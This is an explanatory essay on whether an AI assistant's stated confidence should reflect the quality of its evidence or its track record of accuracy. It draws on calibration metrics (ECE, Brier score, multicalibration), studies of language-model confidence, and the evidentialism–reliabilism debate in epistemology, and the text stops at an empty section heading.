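# Should an AI's Confidence Track the Quality of Its Evidence or Its Own Predictive Accuracy?

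## Two things a confidence statement can mean

A confidence statement tells a listener how sure the speaker is of a claim. Weather forecasters, doctors and intelligence analysts make such statements, and AI assistants now make them too, as a number or in words such as "likely". Suppose a doctor asks an assistant whether a drug will help a patient, and the assistant says it is 70% confident that the drug will work.

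The doctor can take the 70% as a prediction of how often the assistant is right. On this reading, about seven in ten of all the answers it gives at 70% confidence would turn out correct. Researchers call this match between stated confidence and the rate of correct answers calibration. To check it, the doctor needs to know the outcomes for many patients, but not how the assistant arrived at its figures.

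Or the doctor can take the 70% as a report on the evidence, meaning that the studies behind the answer are fairly good but leave room for doubt. Evidence quality is how well the available studies, documents or observations support a claim, given their reliability, relevance, amount and consistency. The doctor can check this by reading the studies, before any patient has taken the drug. But a percentage is an odd unit for evidence quality. GRADE, the most widely used medical system for rating a body of evidence, uses four levels expressed in words, from high to very low certainty.

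### Balance and weight

The two readings can differ even in simple arithmetic. Suppose the 70% comes from a small study in which the drug helped 7 of 10 patients, and that in a large study, a second drug helped 700 of 1,000, also 70%. If three more patients then take each drug and none of the six benefits, the first drug's success rate falls by sixteen percentage points, to 54% (7 of 13), while the second's falls by a fifth of a point, to 69.8% (700 of 1,003).

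The classic statement of this difference is in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), by the economist John Maynard Keynes. On his account, the probability of a conclusion depends on the balance between the favourable and the unfavourable evidence. Its weight depends on the total amount of relevant evidence. New evidence may raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight, because "we have a more substantial basis upon which to rest our conclusion". Keynes added, as a metaphor, that weight measures the sum of the favourable and unfavourable evidence and probability measures the difference.

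*Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (Li, Shung and Stadie, 2026) gives a medical example in which an answer becomes less probable as the evidence improves. A patient who has been tired for two months may seem to be short of iron, and a hasty doctor would stop there. More blood tests may reveal celiac disease, an autoimmune condition that keeps the body from absorbing iron properly, which makes simple iron deficiency a less probable diagnosis. Li and colleagues use the term "evidence state" for a question together with the particular evidence a model has when it answers. The question of what is wrong with this patient has one evidence state before the tests and another after them.

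A single probability does not convey the weight of the evidence behind it. Hill (2019) illustrates this with two urns of black and white balls. You have seen two draws from one urn, one of them black, and a million draws from the other, half of them black. The natural probability that the next ball is black is one half for both urns, so anyone who hears only "one half" cannot tell which urn the speaker means.

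Keynes denied that a probability based on more evidence is more likely to be correct. A probability states what a given body of evidence supports, and it can do so just as accurately when there is little evidence as when there is a lot. He also warned against equating the weight of evidence with a narrow margin of error. In the drug example, the larger study does have the narrower margin, with a standard 95% interval of about 67% to 73%, compared with about 40% to 89% for the small study. But suppose a quantity could be anything from 5 to 9, with the low values the most likely, and new evidence rules out 6 and 7. We now know more than before, yet the remaining possibilities may be more spread out.

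Balance and weight are independent in the sense that neither determines the other, but in practice they are related. A forecaster who knows that most new drugs disappoint would say something lower than 70% after hearing "7 of 10", but about 70% after hearing "700 of 1,000", because the larger sample would override that background knowledge. Keynes was unsure how important the distinction was, and doubted that the theory of weight had much practical significance.

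Here "weight of evidence" has Keynes's sense, the amount of relevant evidence behind a probability. As Peden (2018) points out, lawyers typically use the phrase for the balance of evidence for or against guilt, and other writers use it for how strongly the evidence confirms a hypothesis.

### Four combinations

Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, make a similar distinction for intelligence analysts. They use "probability" for the chance that a statement is true and "confidence" for how far the analyst believes she has a sound basis for judging that chance, and they hold that the two "can vary independently". The chance of drawing a black card from a shuffled deck is one in two and the chance of drawing an ace is one in thirteen, but the reasoning behind both figures is equally solid. An analyst who gives a candidate a 50% chance of winning may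 have a rigorous study showing an even race, or she may know nothing about the race.

Confidence can be accurate or inaccurate, and the evidence behind it can be strong or weak, which gives four combinations. Confidence is "accurate" here if statements of that kind come true about as often as the speaker's confidence implies. The doctors and the juror below are Friedman and Zeckhauser's examples.

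| | Accurate | Not accurate |
|---|---|---|
| **Well evidenced** | A doctor runs a large battery of tests, finds nothing, and tells a patient that a rare disease is very unlikely. | An investor who has read every filing a company ever made is 95% sure that its shares will rise. Such calls come off six times in ten. |
| **Poorly evidenced** | A doctor runs no tests and tells the patient the same thing, because hardly anybody has the disease. | A juror is certain that the defendant is guilty, on the strength of hearsay and a stereotype. |

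The two doctors use the same words, and over a thousand patients both will nearly always be right. But only the doctor with the test results can justify the judgment with evidence about this patient. The other doctor relies on how rare the disease is and will be wrong about every patient who has it, though a good overall record can hide this.

The investor's filings are genuine, relevant and plentiful. The mistake is in the step from the filings to a number, since share prices depend on a great deal that no filing contains. Good evidence limits what a careful person should conclude, but the person still has to draw the conclusion.

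### What a language model puts on the screen

These assistants are language models, which are programs that learn from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. At each step, the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, where a token is a word or piece of a word. The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

This supplies a confidence figure of a sort for anything the model writes. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the formula. For a question x and an answer made of tokens y₁ to y_T, the probability of the whole answer is the product of the steps:

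p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95, their product is about 0.68. Each additional token tends to lower the product, so researchers often take the T-th root, where T is the number of tokens, which here gives 0.88. Either way, the result measures how likely the model was to produce that exact wording. "It works" and "The drug is effective" get separate probabilities, although they mean the same thing to the doctor.

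The other familiar signal is verbalized confidence, where the model writes "I am 70% sure" or "probably". Li and colleagues point out an ambiguity that arises because such a phrase is itself a string of tokens. A model might write "80%" after giving the token "80" a probability of 0.40 and the token "60" a probability of 0.35. The reader sees a firm 80%, although the model was almost as likely to write 60%, and it is unclear which of these figures to trust. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that token probabilities and verbalized confidence are not interchangeable, since a model can be well calibrated in one and badly in the other. They add that users of deployed models see only the generated text.

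Citations are produced differently. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component called a retriever first looks for documents relevant to the question. The language model then writes an answer using those documents, often with a citation after each claim. Asked about the drug, such a system might find two trials and a review, summarize them and link to all three. This approach is now standard in commercial models, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026).

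*Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026) describes two other ways to produce citations. A model can write references from memory, without searching, or a system can write the answer first and then look for supporting documents. Even when the system retrieves documents first, the model may answer from what it memorized in training, or cite a document that has little to do with the claim. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) therefore distinguishes a citation that supports a statement from one that the model also used to produce it.

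An answer that shows a percentage next to three links therefore seems to offer both kinds of report, with the percentage as a forecast and the links as evidence. But the links do not show that the percentage is accurate, because a real source can be mistaken. The 2022 paper on GopherCite, a system that learned to back its answers with verbatim quotations, warned that "not all claims supported by evidence are true". A system that searches well can thus end up in the same cell of the table as the investor.

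### Confidence as a report on the model itself

A confidence statement can also match the model's own internal uncertainty, rather than the outcome or the evidence. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue that it should in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*. They take this uncertainty to be the chance that the model would contradict itself if asked the question again, so "I am confident" means that the model would probably give the same answer. If the doctor asked about the drug ten times and got "it will work" seven times, 70% would be an honest report in this sense, whatever happened to the patient and whatever the trials found.

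*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) scores how closely the wording of an answer matches the model's internal confidence. Each sentence gets two ratings from 0 to 1, one for how decisive it sounds and one for the model's internal confidence. The answer's score is one minus the average gap between the two ratings. For example, a sentence rated 0.95 for decisiveness and 0.70 for confidence scores 0.75.

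Yona and colleagues make a practical case for this target. A model may lack the information to tell its true answers from its false ones, such as whether a drug works. But its uncertainty is part of its own internal state, so in principle it has the information it needs to report it. There is some sign that such a state exists. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that verbalized confidence and token probabilities each helped predict when a model would decline to answer, even after accounting for the other. This is consistent with both being partial measures of a richer internal state.

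Under this proposal, a model that gives the same wrong answer every time may say "I am confident" and still be faithful to its internal state. Yona and colleagues accept this limit, call such errors honest mistakes, and hope to reduce them by improving the model's knowledge. It helps the doctor to know that an answer is unstable, but a stable answer may still be wrong, and the doctor can't learn anything about the trials from its stability.

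Many philosophers have long analysed knowledge as justified true belief, and this analysis helps to distinguish the targets. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) apply its three conditions to language models in *From Evidence to Belief*. A forecast of being right concerns truth, a report on the evidence concerns justification, and a report on internal uncertainty concerns belief, or whatever in a model corresponds to it.

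Developers do not always choose between the two meanings. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, the company asks for "calibrated uncertainty in claims based on evidence and sound reasoning" and also asks the model not to convey "more or less confidence than it actually has". This short paragraph on calibration covers accuracy, evidence and the model's internal state. A model can meet all three standards with one number as long as they agree. They may not agree for the drug that helped 7 of 10 patients, and the paragraph does not rank them.

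### Who is asking

Whether a stated confidence should track the quality of the evidence or the AI's predictive accuracy depends partly on who has to act on it. The doctor has one answer about one patient, and can't tell from the AI's good record on other people's questions whether this answer is one of the seven in ten that are right. But the doctor can read the studies, or postpone the decision and order another test. Keynes thought that when knowledge is slight but can be increased, the best course is often to acquire more, though he could find no clear principle for when to stop.

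An overseer is anyone responsible for judging whether an AI system can be relied on, such as a developer, an auditor, a hospital or a regulator. A hospital deciding whether its staff may use the assistant can gather thousands of past answers and count how many were right, but it is unlikely to be able to read the studies behind each one. The user and the overseer may therefore have good reason to disagree about whether an AI's confidence should track the quality of its evidence or its own predictive accuracy.

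## Calibration to outcomes and what it leaves out

Suppose the doctor's assistant answers 100 yes-or-no questions about drugs. For 50 of them, its search finds good trials, and it gets 45 of those questions right, or 90%. For the other 50, it finds nothing and has to guess, so it gets 25 right, or 50%. Overall, 70 of the 100 answers are right.

The assistant could say "70%" every time. To see why this counts as calibrated, write c for the stated confidence and Y for the result, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the standard definition. A system is calibrated if

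Pr(Y = 1 | c = p) = p

for every confidence level p that it uses. The constant assistant uses only one level, 70%, and is right 70% of the time, so it meets the definition exactly, but the doctor can't tell which of its answers to trust. A two-level assistant, which says 90% when it has found trials and 50% when it has not, also meets the definition, and the doctor learns which answers are guesses.

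Real systems seldom match exactly, so researchers measure the gap. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these differences, giving fuller bins more influence:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Both assistants have an ECE of 0. An overconfident assistant that reports 100% confidence with evidence and 80% without it is off by 10 points on half its answers and 30 points on the rest, so its ECE is 0.20.

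This calculation needs only a confidence score for each answer and a judgment of whether the answer was right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense therefore argue that developers should report calibration for every model, and object that new benchmarks still rank models by accuracy alone. Reporting calibration would identify the overconfident assistant, but it would not distinguish the constant assistant from the two-level one.

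### The Brier score

The Brier score does distinguish them. It is the mean squared gap between stated confidence and result:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (c_i − y_i)²

The constant assistant scores 0.3² = 0.09 on each of its 70 right answers and 0.7² = 0.49 on each of its 30 wrong ones, for an average of 0.21. The two-level assistant scores 0.01 on 45 answers, 0.81 on 5 and 0.25 on 50, for a better (lower) average of 0.17.

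The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually hold. Suppose an answer has a chance p of being right and the assistant states q. The expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The assistant cannot change p(1 − p). The other term is zero when q equals p and grows as the assistant becomes more overconfident or underconfident. For a pure guess, where p is 0.5, the average penalty is 0.25 if the assistant says 50%, 0.29 if it says 70% and 0.41 if it says 90%.

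Squaring the gap between confidence and result keeps the rule from rewarding overstated confidence. If the penalty were the unsquared gap, a forecaster with a 70% chance of being right would receive an average penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% but only 0.30 for reporting 100%. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) points out that ECE is not a proper rule either, because a forecaster who always reports the overall average can get a perfect ECE. Developers can also use proper rules to train models to state their confidence.

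### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

In 1973 Murphy showed that the Brier score is the sum of three parts. Call the overall share of right answers ō. For each confidence level k, let n_k be the number of answers at that level, P_k the stated confidence and ō_k the share that were right. Then:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- reliability = Σ (n_k / N) × (P_k − ō_k)²
- resolution = Σ (n_k / N) × (ō_k − ō)²
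- uncertainty = ō × (1 − ō)

Reliability measures miscalibration, so lower is better, despite the name. Resolution measures how far accuracy at each confidence level departs from overall accuracy, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the overall share of correct answers.

| Assistant | States | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 70% always | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
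| Two-level | 90% or 50% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Overconfident | 100% or 80% | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

The overconfident assistant has the worst score of the three, although it separates good answers from guesses as well as the two-level assistant does. AUROC, which depends only on the order of the confidence scores, is about 0.74 for both and 0.5 for the constant assistant.

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, derives the three parts by comparing a forecaster with two others. One is a recalibrated version, which replaces each stated figure with the share of answers given that figure that were right. The other always states the overall average. Recalibrating the overconfident assistant produces the two-level assistant, and the constant assistant states the overall average. Reliability is therefore 0.22 − 0.17 = 0.05, resolution is 0.21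 − 0.17 = 0.04, and uncertainty is the constant assistant's score of 0.21.

The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert note that statistical correction can always fix reliability in principle, but can't improve resolution. With a record of past results, a developer can turn the overconfident assistant's "100%" into 90% and its "80%" into 50% without changing the model. Relabelling doesn't help the constant assistant, because it says "70%" whether or not an answer is backed by trials.

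Evidence affects the score through resolution. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, showed that every proper score splits in this way and that being better informed improves the resolution term. The two-level assistant could imitate the constant one by ignoring its search results, but not vice versa. So an overseer who cares only about predictive accuracy, and measures it with a proper score, still has a reason to want confidence that responds to evidence. This applies only to evidence that helps tell right answers from wrong ones, so irrelevant trials would add nothing to resolution.

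Because the Brier score combines these parts, the model with the lower score is not always better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which scored 15 models on 200 questions, calls the model with the lowest Brier score "best-calibrated", though that score also reflects resolution and uncertainty. In a weather forecast, the uncertainty term depends on the weather, but when a language model rates its own answers, it depends on ō, the model's accuracy. A more accurate model can therefore get a better score without being better at judging its own answers.

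### A different set of questions

Suppose next month's questions are about newer drugs, and the search finds nothing for 90 out of every 100. The assistant gets 9 of the 10 answers backed by evidence right and 45 of the 90 guesses, so its accuracy falls to 54%. The constant assistant still reports 70% confidence, so its ECE rises from 0 to 0.16 even though the assistant hasn't changed. The two-level assistant now reports 50% confidence most of the time and stays calibrated. Its Brier score worsens from 0.17 to 0.23 because more of the answers are guesses, and the constant assistant's worsens from 0.21 to 0.27.

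Separate confidence levels keep the two-level assistant calibrated when the mix of questions changes, but not when its accuracy on one type of question changes. If its guesses about newer drugs were right only 30% of the time, its 50% confidence in them would also be too high.

A system's calibration therefore depends on the set of questions used to measure it. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) gives the extreme case, in which any confidence above zero is miscalibrated on the questions a model gets wrong, however well calibrated the model is overall. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found a milder case in practice. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, they tested a model trained with a Brier-based reward on two sets of mathematics problems. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder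 set, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Differences in accuracy can also distort comparisons of calibration between models. If two models always give 100% confidence, and one is right on 70% of questions and the other on 90%, their ECEs are 0.30 and 0.10, although they express confidence in the same way. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, found this effect in real models. The larger one model's lead in accuracy, the further its ECE tended to fall below the other's (a correlation of −0.67 over 40 comparisons). When they compared models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong, or equalized accuracy in other ways, the model that had looked better calibrated often came out worse.

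The original figures are still correct, and a user is safer believing "100%" from the model that is right 90% of the time. But a developer can't tell from ECE alone whether a model has become better at recognizing its own mistakes.

### One answer

The doctor usually has only one answer to consider. Suppose the search found nothing and the constant assistant gives its usual 70% confidence. Of all 100 answers, 70% are correct, but only 50% of those without evidence are. This particular answer is either right or wrong, which is why Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) say in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* that the "probability" that a fixed answer to a fixed question is correct may be just 0 or 1. Even where a probability in between makes sense, nobody can learn the right value for every possible question from a limited record.

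Calibration avoids this difficulty because it is a weaker requirement, which Detommaso and colleagues call "a minimal consistency condition". It applies only to the group of answers given the same stated confidence. It doesn't settle whether the doctor should treat this answer as one of the assistant's 100 answers or as one of its 50 guesses. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. If the doctor knows that the search found nothing, 50% is clearly the better figure to act on, even though the 70% is perfectly calibrated.

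### Calibration within groups

An overseer can reduce the problem by requiring calibration within groups as well as overall. Detommaso and colleagues give the example of a model that is overconfident when it cites papers on functional analysis (a branch of mathematics) and underconfident about US state capitals. The two errors can cancel, so the model looks perfectly calibrated overall.

Multicalibration requires a system to be calibrated at every confidence level within every group on a chosen list, and the groups may overlap. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues introduced the idea in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) to prevent discrimination. For example, a lender could estimate that every member of a disadvantaged community has the community's average chance of repaying a loan. These forecasts would be calibrated for the community as a whole, but they would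 harm its most creditworthy members by understating their chances of repaying. Multicalibration rules this out if those members form a group on the list.

To achieve multicalibration, the basic method is for a program to find the combination of group and confidence level that contributes most to the error and replace the stated confidence there with the actual share of right answers. It repeats this until the remaining errors are small. Take the constant assistant, with "evidence found" and "no evidence found" as the groups. The program changes 70% to 90% for the answers with evidence, which lowers the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.19. It then changes 70% to 50% for the answers without evidence, which lowers the score to 0.17 and produces the two-level assistant.

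Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) found a case much like this one in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*. They studied a program that predicts whether a language model's answers are correct, after calibrating it separately for each topic. For computer-security answers that the program rated 70% to 80% likely to be correct, its average confidence was 76.1%, close to the actual accuracy of 74.7%. The language model writes out its reasoning before answering. Where that reasoning had considered several plausible answers, accuracy was only 50.0%, compared with 90.6% for the remaining answers, even though the program's average confidence was about 76% in both groups.

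Adding groups based on features of the written reasoning reduced the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% on four question sets, compared with grouping by topic alone. Fedorova and colleagues also proved that extra groups can help only if they carry information about the system's errors that the existing groups do not.

The groups can't be made arbitrarily small. If every answer formed its own group, a multicalibrated system would have to give the best possible prediction for each one, which it can't learn from a limited record. Small groups contain few known outcomes, so a repair may fit chance results instead of a real pattern. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore require calibration only for groups that a program could have picked out from the data in advance. In the running example, "guesses that turned out right" is not such a group, so it would be unfair to criticize the assistant for giving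 those 25 answers only 50%.

### What still separates the two targets

If an overseer grades the evidence behind each answer and requires calibration within each grade, good average calibration can no longer mask the assistant's guesses. In the 100-answer example, its stated confidence now rises and falls with the evidence, so an accuracy requirement has produced what someone who cares about evidence would also want. The overseer can apply the same requirement to evidence states by checking whether confidence changes correctly when the model has more or less evidence.

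But this agreement depends on better evidence going with higher accuracy, and the investor with the company filings was less accurate than the doctor who ran no tests. Calibration within grades still sets confidence by track record, so it would give the investor's well-evidenced forecasts 60% and the doctor's poorly evidenced ones something like 99%. A report on evidence quality would rank the investor's forecasts higher.

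Two grades of evidence can also get the same figure. If answers based on small studies and answers based on large ones are both right 70% of the time, a multicalibrated assistant reports 70% confidence for both. The doctor would not learn that data from three more patients could change an estimate from a small study a lot but would hardly change one from a large study.

The method also needs an independent judgment of the evidence. Somebody has to define the grades and assign them before the repairs begin, and then wait for outcomes, which a doctor reading the trials doesn't have to do.

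### Rewording and coherence

Two works from 2026 argue that calibration is insufficient for a different reason. They require that confidence stay the same when only the wording changes, and that a system's confidence figures be consistent with each other. Neither requirement favours evidence over accuracy. Rewording a question changes neither the trials nor the patient's outcome, so a shift in confidence is a mistake whether confidence should track evidence or accuracy.

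Xia and colleagues tested five ways of getting a confidence figure from nine language models released in 2024 and early 2025, using 1,000 test questions from each of four sets. They reworded the instructions while keeping the question fixed, with seven versions of the request for a confidence figure and ten of the request for an answer. Robustness is one minus the average standard deviation of confidence across these versions, so 1 means no change. Sensitivity measures how much more confidence varies between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. These are the averages over the nine models:

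| Source of the confidence figure | Brier score | AUROC | Robustness | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability of the answer | 0.287 | 0.729 | 0.916 | 0.194 |
| Token probability, rescaled to fit past results | 0.239 | 0.766 | 0.984 | 0.045 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.382 | 0.629 | 0.904 | 0.065 |
| Probability of "True" when the model checks its answer | 0.276 | 0.774 | 0.939 | 0.229 |
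| Separate program trained to predict correctness | 0.211 | 0.754 | 0.987 | 0.072 |
| Random numbers | 0.337 | 0.489 | 0.728 | 0.091 |

The separate program has the best Brier score and is the most robust, but it is less sensitive to a change of answer than random numbers are. Verbalized confidence has a worse Brier score than random numbers and is the least robust of the five methods. For one answer about a children's television series, GPT-4o's stated confidence ranged from 5% to 95% depending on how the researchers asked for it.

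A simulation in the same paper shows that a system can score well without evaluating its individual answers. Xia and colleagues simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, with ten answers to each. A program that used only the difficulty of each question, and gave all ten answers the same confidence, had an ECE of 0.01, a Brier score of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.83. They call such a program uninformative in practice. That is too harsh, since a doctor would benefit from knowing that a question is hard, but the confidence score would not help the doctor choose between two conflicting answers.

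Comparing a model's confidence in conflicting answers can also expose contradictions. On one biology question, GPT-4o stated 90% confidence in the correct answer, the ovary, and 95% confidence in the Fallopian tube. The two answers can't both be right, so the figures should add up to no more than 100%.

Matta and colleagues built CoherenceBench to test for contradictions of this kind. They asked a Qwen reasoning model 1,500 short factual questions, 16 times each, and measured its confidence in three ways: verbalized confidence, the probability it assigned to "True" when checking its answer, and the share of the 16 tries that gave the same answer. Confidence in the different answers to one question should total 1. Verbalized confidence was off by 5.06 on average, which can happen if a model gives six different answers and is almost certain of each.

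Another test used questions with two steps. To name the country where the author of *Dracula* was born, a model must know that Bram Stoker wrote the book and where he was born. A model should be at least as confident about Stoker's birthplace, once it has been given his name, as about the full question. When confidence was measured by agreement between repeated answers, the model was more confident about the full question in 31% of cases. For verbalized confidence the rate was only 4.9%, but this is no sign of better judgment, because the model said it was nearly 100% confident about almost everything, which left little room for its confidence to differ between questions.

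Chance probably accounts for some of the reversals behind the 31%, because with 16 tries the share can only move in steps of about six points. Agreement between tries also may not accurately measure what the model believes, as Matta and colleagues acknowledge. None of the three measures was well calibrated here, so the experiment does not show a well-calibrated model contradicting itself. On a variant of ECE that squares the gaps, agreement scored 0.25, the "True" probability 0.70 and verbalized confidence 0.78.

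A smaller comparison, on 200 questions, shows more directly that calibration can improve while a model's confidence gets worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Matta and colleagues compared a Llama model with a version trained further on human preferences. Calibration error, based on agreement between tries, fell from 0.365 to 0.325, but AUROC fell from 0.591 to 0.498, which is no better than chance.

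A system could pass every test of robustness and coherence and still be consistently mistaken. But these tests don't require knowing the outcome, so the doctor could try one on the spot by asking the assistant for its confidence again in different words.

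## Is good evidence more than a route to accuracy?

Someone who cares only about accuracy still has a reason to want good evidence, because good evidence usually makes beliefs more accurate. Philosophers disagree about whether there is any other reason. If there is, the assistant could be right nearly every time and still lack good evidence that matters to the doctor; otherwise, a hospital that has thoroughly measured the assistant's accuracy wouldn't need to examine its evidence too.

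### Evidentialism and reliabilism

The dispute concerns justification, which is roughly what a belief needs besides truth to count as knowledge. In *Evidentialism*, Feldman and Conee (1985) argue that belief, disbelief or suspended judgment about a claim is justified if and only if it fits the evidence the person has at the time. For example, our evidence makes it equally likely that the number of ducks in existence is even or odd, so we should suspend judgment.

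A person can have good evidence for a belief without basing the belief on it. Feldman and Conee discuss Alfred, who has good grounds for a conclusion but believes it only because he likes the sound of the sentence. They call his belief justified but not "well-founded", since a well-founded belief must also rest on the evidence that supports it. Similarly, a language model may cite a document that supports its statement but played no part in producing the statement.

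Reliabilism explains justification in terms of accuracy. In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) proposes that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs. Perception, memory and good reasoning qualify, but wishful thinking and guesswork do not. If you think you have seen a mountain goat, your belief is more justified after a good look from 30 yards than after a glimpse from far away, because glimpses mislead people more often. You don't have to be able to defend a belief for it to be justified, so you may still be justified in believing a fact after forgetting your original evidence for it.

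Goldman asks only that reasoning usually give true conclusions when its premises are true, since it can't be expected to do so when they are false. For the conclusion to be justified, the premises must be justified too. An assistant that accurately summarizes a study therefore passes the test for reasoning, but whether its conclusion is justified also depends on how it came to accept the study.

Feldman and Conee object that a process has no single rate of success. Jones looks out of his window one evening, sees a glowing frisbee like the one he gave his daughter, and decides that it is a flying saucer. The process behind his belief could be described as vision, which is generally reliable, as vision at night, which is less so, or as believing in flying saucers despite obvious evidence to the contrary, which is not reliable at all. This is the reference class problem again, and Goldman acknowledged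 the difficulty in 1979. BonJour's textbook chapter *Internalism and Externalism* describes it as unsolved, in that no solution satisfies even a majority of reliabilists.

Neither theory requires people to look for more evidence. Feldman and Conee imagine a physicist so absorbed in admiring his own paper that he fails to notice a colleague's devastating objection. They say that if he was justified in believing his theory before, he still is. Goldman requires people to use what they already know, but not to gather new evidence. An assistant that stopped searching after one favourable trial might therefore satisfy both theories, even though the doctor could reasonably criticise it for not looking further.

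### Reliable without grounds

BonJour introduced the standard case against reliabilism in *Externalist Theories of Empirical Knowledge* (1980). Norman is a clairvoyant whose hunches about where the US president is are always right, but nothing he knows suggests either that he has this power or that he lacks it. He gets a hunch that the president is in New York, believes it, and is right. Simple reliabilism counts his belief as justified because a reliable process produced it. BonJour thinks Norman is irrational, because from his own point of view he has no reason to trust the hunch.

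In BonJour's 1985 book, Norman also believes, on ordinary evidence, that the attorney general is in Chicago (Hauptli, 2013, *Supplement to Lectures on BonJour's Structure of Empirical Knowledge*). BonJour says that if Norman had to bet on either this belief or his belief about the president, it would be rational to choose the one about the attorney general, even though his hunches about the president never fail.

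An observer who knew that Norman's hunches were reliable would bet that he is right about where the president is. BonJour accepts this, and says that such an observer could use Norman as an instrument, like a thermometer. The observer has evidence of Norman's reliability that Norman himself lacks. A known record of accuracy is itself a kind of evidence, so a hospital that has audited the assistant is in the observer's position, and it can put the doctor there too by sharing the results.

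Goldman's 1979 paper already contained a condition that deals with some clairvoyants. A belief is not justified if the person could have used another reliable process, such as thinking properly about evidence they already had, and would then have given up the belief. A clairvoyant who ignores strong evidence that nobody has such powers is therefore not justified, but Norman has no such evidence. Some reliabilists reply that he should have been suspicious anyway, since people in general aren't clairvoyant. BonJour asks why a lack of reasons should count against Norman on a theory that doesn't require reasons.

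Other reliabilists accept that Norman is justified, and some cases support them. Most people can tell without looking that their legs are slightly apart. As the philosopher Robert Fogelin pointed out, they have no idea how they do it and have never thought about it, but nobody would call them irresponsible. Goldman later described a world with "clairvoyance waves", which its inhabitants detect as we detect light, and it seems absurd to deny that the beliefs they form this way are justified.

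Feldman and Conee answer that ordinary perception comes with evidence that Norman lacks. We have conscious experiences of what we perceive, and we have learned from our other senses and from other people that such experiences are usually accurate. People who had used clairvoyance all their lives would presumably have plenty of confirmation too. This makes the evidentialist's demand fairly modest. Norman doesn't need to understand how his power works, and checking a few dozen hunches against the newspapers would be enough.

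### Good grounds without reliability

The opposite objection to reliabilism involves a victim of deception. In *Justification, Truth, and Coherence*, Lehrer and Cohen (1983) imagine that a demon has made our perception, memory and reasoning unreliable without our noticing. Graham gives a modern version in *The New Evil Demon Problem at 40*, in which Norma is walking around a park while her mental duplicate, Vicki, floats in a vat and a computer gives her exactly the same experiences. Norma's beliefs about her surroundings are mostly true and Vicki's are overwhelmingly false, but Vicki has reasoned just as carefully from the same experiences.

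Simple reliabilism implies that Norma's beliefs are justified and Vicki's are not. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem*, most philosophers who have discussed the case find this wrong. Cohen argued that if a belief is appropriate to the available evidence, the believer is not responsible for circumstances "beyond his ken".

Graham describes two kinds of reply. Some reliabilists agree that Vicki is rational but insist that her beliefs are unjustified, because justification is supposed to be a good route to truth and her perception isn't one. Others judge the process by how it performs in more suitable conditions. Goldman suggested in 1986 that these should be "normal worlds", which match our general beliefs about the actual world. On that view Vicki's beliefs are justified, but those of the people who detect clairvoyance waves are not, and Goldman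 gave up the idea two years later. BonJour adds that reliability in normal worlds doesn't make a belief likely to be true in the world where the believer actually is.

The same complaint applies to evidentialism, since fitting her evidence doesn't make Vicki's beliefs likely to be true either. Feldman and Conee accept that beliefs can be well-founded in a world where most evidence misleads, so their kind of justification doesn't guarantee even a moderate success rate. Learning that Vicki was justified wouldn't help you find out what was in the park, though it would help you decide whether she had been careless. An assistant that conscientiously reviews a set of forged trials is in much the same position.

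Several philosophers therefore distinguish two kinds of justification. Lehrer and Cohen call a belief "personally" justified if it is probable given everything the person accepts, including her assumptions about her own reliability. It has "verific" justification if it would still be probable after her errors were removed. Vicki has only the personal kind.

BonJour tentatively allows that both conceptions are legitimate because they answer different questions. Comparing success rates from the outside makes sense if I want to know which way of organizing research works best, but I need reasons that I actually have to find out whether my own beliefs are likely to be true. BonJour gives priority to the second question, because a claim that some process is reliable is only hypothetical until somebody has reasons to believe it. The same problem arises in an audit of the assistant, because the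 auditor needs evidence to decide which answers were right.

### Deriving the rules of evidence from accuracy

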